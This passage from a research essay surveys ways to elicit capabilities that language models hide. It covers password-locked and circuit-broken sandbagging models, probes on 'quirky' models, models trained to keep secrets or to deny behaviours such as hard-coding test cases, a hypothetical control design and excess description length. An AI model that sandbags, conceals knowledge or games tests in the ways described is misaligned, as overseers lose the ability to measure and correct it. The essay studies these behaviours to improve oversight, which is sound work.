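A few examples, rather than hundreds, are sometimes enough to recover performance on multiple-choice questions. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used a prompt to make Mistral-24B answer general-knowledge questions badly, which lowered its accuracy to 24%. Fine-tuning on four correctly answered questions raised this to 68% on average, and sixteen questions did no better. A prompt probably hides an ability less thoroughly than training does. Results were less reliable on Qwen3-32B, where four questions gave an average of 64% but the standard deviation over five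 runs was 19 percentage points. An evaluator who fine-tuned that model only once could easily have got a poor result by chance.

### Why critiques stayed below the ceiling

The ceiling for each task is the locked model's accuracy with the password. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations brought accuracy close to the ceiling for code, mathematics and multiple choice, but left it well below the ceiling for critiques.

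In the critique result, accuracy rose after a few demonstrations and then levelled off, even though the same model did considerably better with the password. An evaluator who saw only this rise and plateau, and had no password, might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model was now explaining every mistake it could recognise.

The demonstrations seem to have been the problem, because accuracy came very close to the ceiling when the researchers fine-tuned the locked model on critiques written by the strong model. The strong model had first learned from GPT-4's critiques and then improved through further training that rewarded critiques for being close to GPT-4's. Greenblatt and colleagues think the locked model probably could not imitate GPT-4's own critiques well.

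Part of the gap may reflect the strong model's skill at producing text that scores well, rather than a better understanding of the bugs. A critique counted as correct if an automatic measure rated it similar enough to GPT-4's explanation, and the researchers set the threshold after judging 50 critiques by hand. The strong model's training rewarded high scores on the same measure.

Even so, a reporter could have the same problem. If labellers explain their verdicts in terms the model would never use, it may learn to imitate their explanations poorly and leave out things it knows. One remedy is to have the model write several explanations, have labellers pick the correct ones, and train on those.

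Poor demonstrations also limited how much of the hidden ability fine-tuning recovered. Locked models fine-tuned on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, became more accurate than Llama but often stayed far below their ceiling, and adding more of Llama's answers did not close the gap. The improvement over Llama is probably the weak-to-strong generalisation that Burns and colleagues found in 2023. A developer whose labels come from hurried reviews may face the same limit.

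### Training on poor answers can raise accuracy

As a sanity check, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from the weak model. The locked models already imitated these answers when they had no password, so this training should have had little effect. But accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks, and training on a few weak answers could raise it more than training on many.

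The extra training may have disturbed the lock. The researchers tried several ways to build a firmer lock and found a reliable fix only for multiple choice. They first trained the multiple-choice model to match another model's probabilities for each option. Training the lock on the correct answers instead made the effect much smaller. In a toy task described below, only models that learned the task before the lock showed the effect, though the researchers call that finding preliminary.

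The gain was small compared with the gain from training on good demonstrations, and it was largest after four times as much training. It therefore explains only a small part of the main results. But it shows that fine-tuning can improve accuracy for reasons that have little to do with the content of the examples.

The same check would be useful for a reporter. Developers could fine-tune a second copy of the agent on verdicts no better than the agent's own, then test whether it flags more bad edits. If it does, the labels are very unlikely to have taught it to recognise them. A negative result would be inconclusive, because the agent may know about the edits but still need better labels to start reporting them.

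### Other subjects and other passwords

Elicitation is easier to establish when the demonstrations and the test cover different subjects, because a model cannot learn biology from solved geometry problems. The researchers fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from one part of a task and tested them on the other parts. They divided the mathematics problems by topic and also by difficulty, and the multiple-choice questions into broad subject groups such as biology and law. They also locked one model on both code and mathematics, then gave it demonstrations of only one.

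Accuracy on the parts the demonstrations left out was usually as high as when the demonstrations covered everything. This was hardly surprising for mathematics, since a handful of examples had already unlocked the whole task. Multiple choice was a stronger test of transfer, and there the amount of transfer depended on the subject.

Transfer occurred even when each subject had its own password and the model had learned to answer badly if it saw a password for the wrong subject. However, these locks hid less ability to begin with, since the models did better without the password and worse with it, especially when the subjects were hard to tell apart.

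Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that "give the true answer" may be more prominent inside the model than "give the true answer about biology". Fine-tuning on one subject would then switch on the general habit. Similarly, a reporter trained to flag edited tests might also flag copied databases. This would be good evidence that the labels hadn't taught it about databases. But "say what a reviewer would say" is also a general habit, so a human simulator could show the same transfer.

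Locking also spread to a subject that the researchers left out of the locking set. The model still performed poorly on that subject, and demonstrations from it were no more effective than usual. Training that discourages a model from mentioning one kind of problem could similarly make it less likely to mention others.

The password can also be the language and notation of a problem. In another variation, the model learned to solve mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish with a different notation for formulas. Fine-tuning on a few good Spanish solutions was enough to improve its performance in Spanish. An agent that describes its shortcuts in one format and omits them in another may also need only a few examples to describe them in both.

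### Rewards in place of demonstrations

When nobody can write good answers but people or programs can recognise them, developers can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. In the simplest version, expert iteration, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts, and they repeated this 50 times.

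For code and critiques, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance if the weak answers were good enough to begin with. It worked less well for mathematics because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were few correct attempts to reward. Reinforcement learning failed when the researchers locked a model to produce tokens (pieces of words) from a fixed random distribution, because there were no good answers to reward. Fine-tuning on a few mediocre answers before reinforcement learning often helped.

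Reinforcement learning clearly failed in one of Roger's earlier tests, which used much smaller models. The models learned to add a list of one-digit numbers step by step. Without the password, they added lists of up to six numbers correctly but skipped everything after the sixth number in longer lists. Reinforcement learning barely improved their accuracy on the longer lists in any of four runs, although Roger thought that more time and expertise might have solved this task.

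His other task was writing enthusiastic product reviews, which the locked model easily learned to do through reinforcement learning. A model that had no lock and had only been fine-tuned on reviews with three stars or fewer learned it just as easily. The locked model's recovery therefore did not depend on the good reviews in its locking set. Without that comparison, the recovery would have looked like a successful unlocking.

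A reporter that only answers yes or no would rarely have this problem, because even random flags are sometimes right. But if a reporter has to write explanations and never mentions that an edited test hides a bug, a reviewer cannot reward it for mentioning this, even if the model has detailed knowledge of the edit.

### How far the results carry over

Fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, so a lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to remove. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues used a toy task small enough to train models from scratch. The model must apply several functions in a row, drawn from 32 simple ones that each turn four digits into four others. The weak answers treat 16 of the functions as if they left the digits unchanged.

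Some models learned the task before the lock, while others learned both at once. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the number was still small. Models that had seen more locking data were also harder to unlock. The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends partly on how firmly the ability is locked, which makes it an imperfect measure of how much the model had to learn. These models had only 18 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the ones in the main experiments.

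The locked models could also follow a very simple rule of answering well if the password was present and badly if it wasn't. Real models may fail to show an ability for more complicated reasons. The weak model had also practised imitating the strong one, so it usually produced some answers that reinforcement learning could reward. This may not be true in other settings.

The most important objection to applying these results to reporting is that the hidden ability was unusually easy for training to find. During locking, a model went through about 5,000 mathematics problems eight times, with a strong answer each time, so it had practised giving roughly 40,000 good answers before anyone tried to unlock it. A coding agent might understand what an edited test does but never have practised flagging one. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that such an agent could need many more examples, and that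 their results are less informative about models that underperform by accident than about models that do so deliberately.

In a post about the experiments, Roger and Greenblatt take the results as a good reason to expect elicitation to be fairly easy when the right answer is salient to the model. They think the right answer probably is salient to a model that performs badly in order to deceive its developers. Elicitation could still be harder than in the experiments, because such a model would have to work out good answers for itself, whereas a password-locked model has seen examples of them. The model might also influence what it learns from the fine-tuning, for instance by improving only on the training tasks. On the other hand, smarter models generally need fewer fine-tuning examples.

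An agent that merely fails to mention an edited test is closer to the accidental case. A reporter may therefore need more than one label to learn, and even if it needs thousands, the labels may not have taught it everything.

### Locks that resist fine-tuning

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, later built a stronger lock by adding circuit breaking to a password-locked model. This training changes the model's internal state whenever the password is missing, whereas an ordinary lock only has to change the answer. On multiple-choice questions, a suitable prompt could still bring out the ability with either lock, but steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the internal state, could not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked against the stronger lock. The researchers concluded that evaluators should use fine-tuning wherever possible.

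Two studies from 2026 suggest that fine-tuning can also fail. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On models with ordinary locks, fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the accuracy lost without the password. On a circuit-broken model, it recovered at most 19%. That model still had the ability, since its accuracy with the password was within 4 percentage points of the original model's.

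The ordinary locks in that study may have been easy to remove. Without the password, the models learned to give wrong answers, and one had a gap of 98 points, meaning it got almost every question wrong. Guessing among four options gets about a quarter right, so a model that scores this much lower has to recognise the right answer and avoid it. Unlocking it may require little more than reversing that behaviour. When a locked model imitates weak answers instead, its mistakes don't show whether it can recognise the right answer.

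Niyigaba and colleagues tested models that Hofstätter and colleagues had locked, and got quite different results. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions the models answered correctly after each treatment. "Base" and "instruct" are versions of the same Mistral model before and after training to follow instructions.

| Treatment | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
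|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Training a few selected internal components | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

For the last row, Niyigaba and colleagues adjusted only some attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text. They chose heads whose activity became less coordinated with that of related heads when the model hid its ability.

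No treatment was best on all four models. On the password-locked instruct model, ordinary fine-tuning reached 18%, which is below chance, while five examples in the prompt reached 51%. An evaluator who relied on fine-tuning alone would have badly underestimated this model's ability. Fine-tuning may have done poorly because there was too little training data. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on four examples in their main comparison. If they used as few here, the shortfall would fit the earlier finding that multiple choice can take hundreds. But that would not explain why fine-tuning worked better on the circuit-broken base model than on the one with the supposedly weaker lock.

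Some methods recover an ability without any training. Le and colleagues compared a model's internal state with and without the password and took the average difference as a direction. At five layers of the locked model, they then set the state's position along that direction to the value it usually has when the password is present. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on the eleven ordinary locks. The weights stayed the same and the model saw no correct answers, so the procedure could not have taught it anything about the questions. It needs some examples of the model answering honestly, which the password supplied. A version without the password recovered only about 28% of the gap on the one model they tried.

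The method also appeared to recover 89% of the gap on the circuit-broken model from Hofstätter and colleagues when Le and colleagues looked only at which answer letter the model preferred. When they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and coherent answers recovered 35% of the gap. An evaluator learns as little from a yes-or-no flag as from an answer letter, so they should also ask a reporter to explain what the edit did.

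In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) simplified the intervention to a change at a single layer and tested it on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It unlocked the ability in 28 of 33 runs when the lock came from a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It failed on the circuit-broken models no matter which layer they changed. They could restore those models' full ability only by inserting the internal data that a model stores when it reads the password.

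How well these methods work depends on how the model came to hide its ability. Le and colleagues found a direction in models told to answer badly, but it recovered about 0% of the gap in models fine-tuned to answer badly. Directions did carry over well from school science to questions about hazardous biology. An agent that leaves an edited test out of its summary has usually been neither told nor fine-tuned to answer badly, so a direction taken from a locked model may not work on it.

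## Test models whose knowledge of a bad action is known in advance

Password-locked models are trained to hide skills such as programming. A model that reports unwanted actions also needs to know particular facts, such as whether an edit to a test hides a bug or corrects a mistake. To test whether fine-tuning brings out such facts, researchers can train a model to answer wrongly about something it already knows, or teach it a new fact and then train it to deny that fact.

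### Alice's answers and Bob's

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer the same questions in two ways. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and had systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. The researchers wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and trained eight base models on each, making 96 "quirky" models. The base models had between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

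Bob's errors follow a rule in each set. He puts a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and he accepts someone as the author of a book if the first name is right. A code reviewer makes the same kind of error if they approve every edit whose note calls the old test outdated.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes to recover the correct answers. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal state and outputs a verdict, which makes it a very simple reporter. The researchers trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in the prompt, and then tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob's name instead. Developers are in much the same position when they can check an agent's simple edits but not its complicated ones.

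On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either. The direct translator and the human simulator fit correct labels equally well for a similar reason. On Bob's questions, the correct answer and the model's answer can differ, which makes it possible to tell which one a probe reads. Probes on the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's.

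The researchers scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true case above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On the hard questions, a probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best of the seven probing methods scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, recovering 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those it was trained on.

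The truth was readable even when the models didn't need it to produce Bob's errors. For example, the best method recovered 92% of the gap on Bob's hemisphere question, which the model can answer without knowing a city's latitude. It recovered 81% for addition, where the model plausibly does need the correct sum, because Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. In two of the sets, capital cities and authors, the models hardly learned Bob's errors, so there was almost no gap to recover and the percentages mean little. Anyone building such a model has to check that its default answers are wrong.

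Probes have since done worse on larger models. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested two kinds of probe for detecting lies. Their median accuracies were 85% and 81% on models told to lie in the prompt, but 52% and 65% on models trained to lie, where 50% is chance. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because detecting a lie is a different task from reading off the correct answer, but it suggests that success on one type of test model may not carry over to another.

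### Models trained to keep a secret

A quirky model doesn't hide its knowledge, since anyone can elicit it by putting Alice's name in the prompt. In 2025, researchers began to build models that deny what they know. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The word was not in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from example hints.

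Later that year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) added two more kinds of secret. One model follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits, but refuses to decode it for the user. Another gives advice that assumes the user is a woman (or, in a second version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

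A smaller model then had to guess each secret. Starting the secret-keeping model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and letting it continue revealed the gender and the coded instruction more than 90% of the time. Having it write the user's side of the conversation worked about as well. Both methods mostly failed on the Taboo models because training had strongly suppressed the English word, though asking for the word in another language helped. None of these methods changes the model's weights or supplies the answer, so they could not have taught the model its secret.

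Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours and then trained not to confess to it. In one behaviour, which is close to the coding agent's, the model hard-codes the test cases of impossible problems and presents the result as a complete solution. An investigating agent that could only chat with the models made ten guesses about each one, and at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had the models continue many pieces of plain text outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0%.

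The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents describing their behaviour and given the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training. On the hard-coding model, one tool found internal features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

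Those investigators studied the models from outside, whereas Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) fine-tuned models to report on themselves, which is closer to training a reporter. They made hundreds of copies of one base model, gave each a known behaviour, and trained a single add-on that made every copy describe its own behaviour. When they attached the add-on to the AuditBench models, which differed from the models it was trained on, it produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56. *Split Personality Training* (2026) has a similar aim, but trains a second persona inside the model.

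In a smaller test on two behaviours, one of them hard-coding test cases, the models described their behaviour in 22% and 26% of responses with the add-on and never without it. The add-on's training had included no descriptions of those behaviours, so it seems to have taught the models to report their behaviour using knowledge they already had.

However, a model trained to confess may confess to things it hasn't done. Shenoy and colleagues attached an add-on to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, and 33.0% of the responses mentioned such behavior. The figure was 15.8% for similar models that do not underperform, so almost half of the apparent detection rate would have occurred without any underperformance.

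### Two models and one set of labels

The comparison with similar models suggests a way to test flagging labels on the coding agent. The design below is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. It needs an informed model that knows which edits hide bugs and an uninformed control that gets the same fine-tuning but lacks that knowledge.

Developers invent a programming library with 300 functions and toss a coin for each to decide whether it should round up or down. Suppose a function returns 13 for an input of 12.4, and an agent changes the expected value in the function's test from 12 to 13. The edit corrects the test if the function should round up, but hides a bug if it should round down. Someone who sees only the edit cannot tell which, because the rounding direction was decided by a coin toss.

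The developers start with two copies of the same base model and proceed as follows:

1. They fine-tune the informed model on documents about the library that mention every rounding rule. The control gets the same documents with each rule replaced by some other detail, such as who maintains the function.
2. They lock both models, using edits to 100 of the functions. With a password in the prompt, the training answers are correct. Without it, they are the verdicts of a careless labeller, who approves an edit whenever the agent's note calls the old test outdated.
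3. They fine-tune both models, without the password, on identical and correct flagging labels for edits to another 100 functions.
4. They test both on edits to the last 100 functions, half of which hide bugs.

Each step must use different functions. The control can memorise the coin tosses for 200 functions from the correct answers in step 2 and the labels in step 3, but these reveal nothing about the last 100. Before step 3, the developers can use the password to check that the informed model judges edits to those 100 functions well and that the control is right about half the time.

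Suppose the informed model, now a reporter, gets 85% of the final test right and the control gets 80%. The 85% would then be weak evidence of elicitation, because the control did almost as well without the informed model's knowledge. The control can't predict a coin toss, but the edits may contain other clues. If the agent's notes tend to be vague when an edit hides a bug, both models will learn from the labels to flag vague notes.

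A version of the measure that Mallen and colleagues used takes this into account. Let $R$ be the informed reporter's score, $C$ the control's score after the same labels, and $P$ the informed model's score with the password. The share of hidden knowledge that the labels brought out is roughly

$$\frac{R - C}{P - C}$$

If $R$ is 85% and $P$ is 95%, the share is one third when the control scores 80% and three quarters when it scores 55%, even though the reporter's own score is the same in both cases.

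| Informed reporter | Control | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Near 50% | The labels elicited the rounding rules. They could not have taught them. |
| High | High | Clues in the edits are enough to do well, so the reporter's score is no evidence of elicitation. It may or may not also use the rules. |
| Near 50% | Near 50% | The labels did not bring out the rules. If the password still does, the informed model has the knowledge and the fine-tuning failed to reach it. |
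| Near 50% | High | The comparison is faulty. The rules may have leaked into the control's documents, or the lock may have taken hold more firmly in the informed model. |

A score a little above 50% doesn't prove that the control knows something. A control that makes one guess per function and sticks to it will often score 5 percentage points above or below 50% by chance, however many edits the developers write for each function.

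The developers could also test both models on new edits to the 100 functions in the flagging labels. The control should do better on these functions, because the labels reveal their rounding rules. If it does well on them but stays near 50% on the others, it has learned facts from its labels. If the informed reporter does equally well on both groups, it is probably using knowledge from the documents.

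The control needs as much fine-tuning as the informed model, so it can't be the untouched base model. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a small add-on, changed the models' internal activity in a way that a classifier could detect almost perfectly, whatever the training data contained. A method that reads internal activity could mistake that change for a difference in knowledge.

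### Checking that the control is ignorant

Questioning alone can't show that the control hasn't learned the rules. But if the developers toss the coins after the base model's training has ended, the results can't have been in its training data, which is good reason to believe that the control hasn't learned them.

Facts that merely sound new are less safe. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on false news about events after its original training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries. Even before this training, the model often agreed with the false versions, because the true events had been surprising and the false ones were easy to guess. Rounding rules that developers chose by hand could have the same problem, for instance if functions that calculate discounts usually rounded down.

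A control model can also start with some of the knowledge being tested. Cywiński and colleagues compared their models trained to keep secrets with the untuned base models. Information extracted from a base model's internals did not help the guesser identify the Taboo word or the user's gender. It helped slightly with the coded instruction, because the base model could already decode some Base64.

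For the rounding rules, the developers could take a spare copy of the control, fine-tune it on correct verdicts for 50 of the final test functions, and test it on the other 50. One function's coin toss doesn't predict another's, so a score clearly above chance would reveal a leak or a clue in the edits. They should then discard the copy, because it has been trained on some of the answers.

### Whether the informed model knows the rules

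The informed model may also not have learned the rules properly. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) had hoped to plant a belief by fine-tuning and then assume the model held it, but they concluded that researchers have to test for a planted belief much as they would for any other. A model might complete the sentence "this function rounds" correctly and still not apply the rule when it writes a program.

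Slocum and colleagues tested whether planted facts behave like facts learned in ordinary training. They checked whether a model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal state resembles its state for true statements. To test the first, for example, they trained a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven. Models trained on 40,000 varied documents about a planted fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, often passed all three checks. Models that got the fact from the prompt instead of training gave it up when challenged.

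Facts that contradict basic knowledge were fragile even after training on documents. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Arbitrary rounding rules for an invented library don't contradict anything the model knows, so they should be among the easier facts to teach. To check whether the informed model has learned them, developers could ask it to write an invoicing program that calls the library's functions, without mentioning tests or edits. They could then see whether the program allows for the rounding.

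Many existing test models have not passed checks this strict. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available models and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. For the password-locked and AuditBench models, for instance, the builders had checked only behaviour. Cooney and colleagues looked for the hidden belief in the written reasoning of their own 13 models, then tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks. One task was to translate a sentence into French, where word endings can depend on the speaker's gender. On such tasks, the newer of their two base models acted on the planted belief about the user's gender 78% of the time. An earlier model that was supposed to treat users as women still assumed they were men 23% of the time.

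This kind of checking is partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because a belief that no method can detect will never count as verified. Checking can also put knowledge back into a model, for instance if researchers use data that mentions a secret to undo the model's training to keep it.

Smith and colleagues raise a further doubt about models trained to answer wrongly on cue. They compare such a model to a dog that has learned to whine at the door to get into the garden, without intending to mislead its owner. The locked model may likewise approve edits by reflex, without consulting the rounding rule. This is a serious problem for research on lying, where the model must believe the opposite of what it says, but it matters less here. The design can still show whether labels bring out knowledge the model wasn't using, though it provides little evidence about a model that deliberately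 conceals what it knows.

### What a planted secret cannot represent

A planted fact may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes 33 models, each fine-tuned for a single narrow purpose. An automated investigator could often work out that purpose by comparing a model's internal activity with that of the original model, even on unrelated text. The paper recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning. Cywiński and colleagues had found that methods that read a model's internals worked unrealistically well on an early version of their Taboo models, so they rebuilt the models with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data. Locking adds to the problem because it gives the model practice at producing the right answers.

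The rounding rules are also stored facts, whereas a coding agent usually has to work out what an edit does by reading the code. It may do this only partly, or only when the task requires it. The Base64 model is somewhat closer to this case, since it has to decode a secret given in the prompt. A design based on that model would teach the test model a skill, such as reading an invented programming language, and not teach it to the control.

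The design cannot test whether fine-tuning elicited or taught the standard by which people disapprove of an action. That would require a control model without the knowledge that people object to hidden bugs, but any model trained on enough text to review code has also been trained on many complaints about them.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models whose developers trained them to avoid certain subjects, rather than models with secrets planted for an experiment. These models gained their knowledge in ordinary training, which removes the worry about artificial traces, but they are harder to work with. One model gave so few truthful answers that the researchers had to generate another 300 responses to have enough to compare. The models also lack a matching control, which would require training a new model from scratch on text without the censored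 facts.

Developers have the same problem with a real coding agent, because they cannot make a copy that never learned to recognise a bad edit. They can use the two-model design to choose labels and a training procedure that bring out planted knowledge, but when they apply that procedure to the agent, they get only the informed reporter's score.

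## Measuring how much the fine-tuning data taught

Developers of a real agent have no copy that lacks the relevant knowledge to compare the reporter with, but they do have its training log. The log shows how well the reporter predicted each label just before training on it. These predictions should become good after a few labels if the agent already contained the knowledge of which edits hide bugs, and improve more slowly if the labels had to supply it.

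*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, by Donoway, Joren, Roger and Leike, measures in bits how much the fine-tuning data taught the model. Elicitation should take few bits because the data only has to indicate which of the model's existing abilities to use.

Counting labels is a simpler measure but an unreliable one, because some labels convey far more than others. Greenblatt and colleagues often needed one demonstration to elicit programming ability and hundreds to elicit multiple-choice ability, although both abilities were already present. Accuracy also can't distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it, because a model that lacks the ability and a model that has it but doesn't show it can have the same score both before and after fine-tuning.

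### A message between two people

Excess description length (EDL) is easiest to explain as a problem of sending a message. A sender has trained a reporter on 200 logged actions and their labels. A receiver has the same actions and an identical copy of the untrained model, but no labels. The sender wants the receiver to end up with the same reporter.

Sending the numbers inside the trained model could take billions of bits. It is much cheaper to send the labels and let the receiver repeat the training:

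1. Both people run their copies of the model on the first action and get the same probabilities for "unwanted" and "acceptable".
2. The sender encodes the true label in a code that uses short messages for likely labels and long ones for unlikely labels. A label costs as many bits as the model's loss on it.
3. The receiver decodes the label, and both people train their copies on it in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical.
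4. They repeat this for the second action, using the slightly improved model, and so on to the last.

The total number of bits is the prequential description length, from "predictive" and "sequential".

Not all of those bits end up as something the reporter has learned. Even the finished reporter cannot predict every label, because some labels are close calls or slips. To estimate how many bits this accounts for, developers take the finished reporter's average loss on held-out labels and multiply it by the number of training labels. EDL is what remains after they subtract it:

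$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the model's loss on label $y_i$ for action $x_i$ after training on only the earlier labels. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished reporter's average loss on the held-out labels.

Training often goes over the same labels several times. The receiver already has the labels after the first pass, so later passes add nothing to the sum. They can still lower the held-out loss, which raises EDL because the reporter has extracted more from the same data. When training uses batches, developers add up the losses on each batch, measured before the model updates on it. They can therefore compute EDL from an ordinary training log and a held-out test.

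### Two hundred flags

In a made-up example, developers train two reporters on 200 labels each, and half of the actions are unwanted. Both reporters start with a loss of 0.9 bits per label, barely better than guessing, and finish at 0.1 bits, which corresponds to giving the right verdict a probability of about 93%.

The quick reporter's loss stays at 0.9 bits for the first 10 labels and then drops to 0.1. The 200 labels take 10 × 0.9 + 190 × 0.1 = 28 bits. The finished reporter would need 200 × 0.1 = 20 bits for the same number of new labels, so the EDL is 8 bits.

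The gradual reporter's loss falls in a straight line over all 200 labels. It averages 0.5 bits per label, so the labels take about 100 bits to encode, and the EDL is about 80 bits.

The two finished reporters perform equally well, so the tenfold difference in EDL comes entirely from how fast they learned. The quick reporter's 8 bits are enough to pick one item from a list of 256, so its training could plausibly have selected one of a few hundred ways of judging actions that the model already had. With the slower reporter's 80 bits, the labels could have supplied much more.

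Developers can also learn from how EDL changes with the amount of data. The table shows what they would find if they repeated the training on smaller and larger sets, assuming that each reporter uses every label once and does as well on held-out actions as on its latest training labels.

| Training labels | Quick reporter, total EDL | Quick reporter, EDL per label | Gradual reporter, total EDL | Gradual reporter, EDL per label |
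|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 8 | 0.16 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.08 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 8 | 0.04 | 80 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 8 | 0.02 | 80 | 0.20 |

The quick reporter's EDL per label only falls, because every label after the tenth is redundant. The gradual reporter's EDL per label rises until it has finished learning and then falls. With only 10 or 50 labels, the gradual reporter has the lower total EDL because it has hardly learned anything, so a low EDL is evidence of elicitation only when the reporter has also become much better at the task.

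### Labels that carry no pattern

Donoway and colleagues work through several simplified cases, and most of them correspond to something that happens with flags.

If coin tosses decide the labels, each label takes 1 bit to encode during training, and each new label still takes 1 bit with the finished reporter. EDL is then zero on average, however long training lasts, because even perfectly memorising the 200 tosses doesn't help the reporter predict the next one. But if memorising makes the reporter overconfident, its held-out loss might rise to 1.3 bits per label, and EDL would be 200 − 260 = −60 bits. A clearly negative EDL is a sign that training went on too long.

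The uninformed control for the invented library should also have an EDL close to zero, because its labels contain no information about functions they don't cover. That low EDL would not mean that the training had elicited the rules.

EDL does not count memorised labels because it subtracts the loss on held-out data. A related quantity, regret, instead subtracts the finished model's loss on the training labels. After the reporter has memorised 200 coin tosses, its regret is about 200 bits, while its EDL is zero. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that when a model fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained parameters, and derives a bound on generalisation from this. That gives some theoretical support for treating first-pass losses as a measure of stored information.

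The coin-toss case also suggests a control that takes little effort. Developers can shuffle the labels among the actions, train a second copy of the model on the shuffled data, and calculate its EDL. If the value is far above zero, the measurement reflects something other than the connection between actions and verdicts.

For flags, a shuffled value slightly above zero is common and harmless, because shuffling doesn't change the percentage of actions labeled unwanted. If that percentage is 5%, a copy that starts out giving both verdicts equal odds can still learn that flags are rare, and its loss would fall from 1 bit to about 0.29. Subtracting the shuffled run's value from the real run's gives a better estimate of what the labels taught about the actions themselves.

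### One label that settles the rule

Even a yes-or-no label, which seems to provide at most 1 bit, can have a large effect on a model that already has several complete rules and is only unsure which one to apply. The paper's example is the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could sensibly be answered with "4" or "a simple addition problem". One demonstration shows which sort of answer the developers want, and the model can then answer thousands of other questions the same way.

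Suppose an untrained copy of the coding agent assigns equal probability to eight interpretations of what a flag is for, such as marking edits that hide bugs, any edit to a test, or changes to somebody else's files. If four of the interpretations would flag a particular edit, that edit's label takes 1 bit to encode and rules out four of the eight. Three well-chosen labels leave one interpretation, for a total EDL of 3 bits. The reporter may then judge every later action excellently, using skill the model already had before fine-tuning.

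One label can also be enough to identify the right idea, if only one of the eight ideas predicts it. The model gave that label a probability of one in eight, so it contributes 3 bits. Donoway and colleagues limit the contribution of a yes-or-no label to 1 bit. This limit is correct on average but not for each label, since a label with a low enough probability can contribute any number of bits.

This explains why a small EDL is consistent with elicitation. It also shows that labels are useful when they cover edits on which the model's candidate ideas disagree. If two ideas agree on every labelled edit, training rules out neither, and the reporter's verdicts on other edits depend on which idea the model was already more likely to use.

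### Rare kinds of action

EDL is an average over all the actions in the log, so it can miss teaching that affects only a few. If a reporter learns a rule that saves $\Delta$ bits on each action in a fraction $\pi$ of the log, the average saving is only $\pi\Delta$ bits per action.

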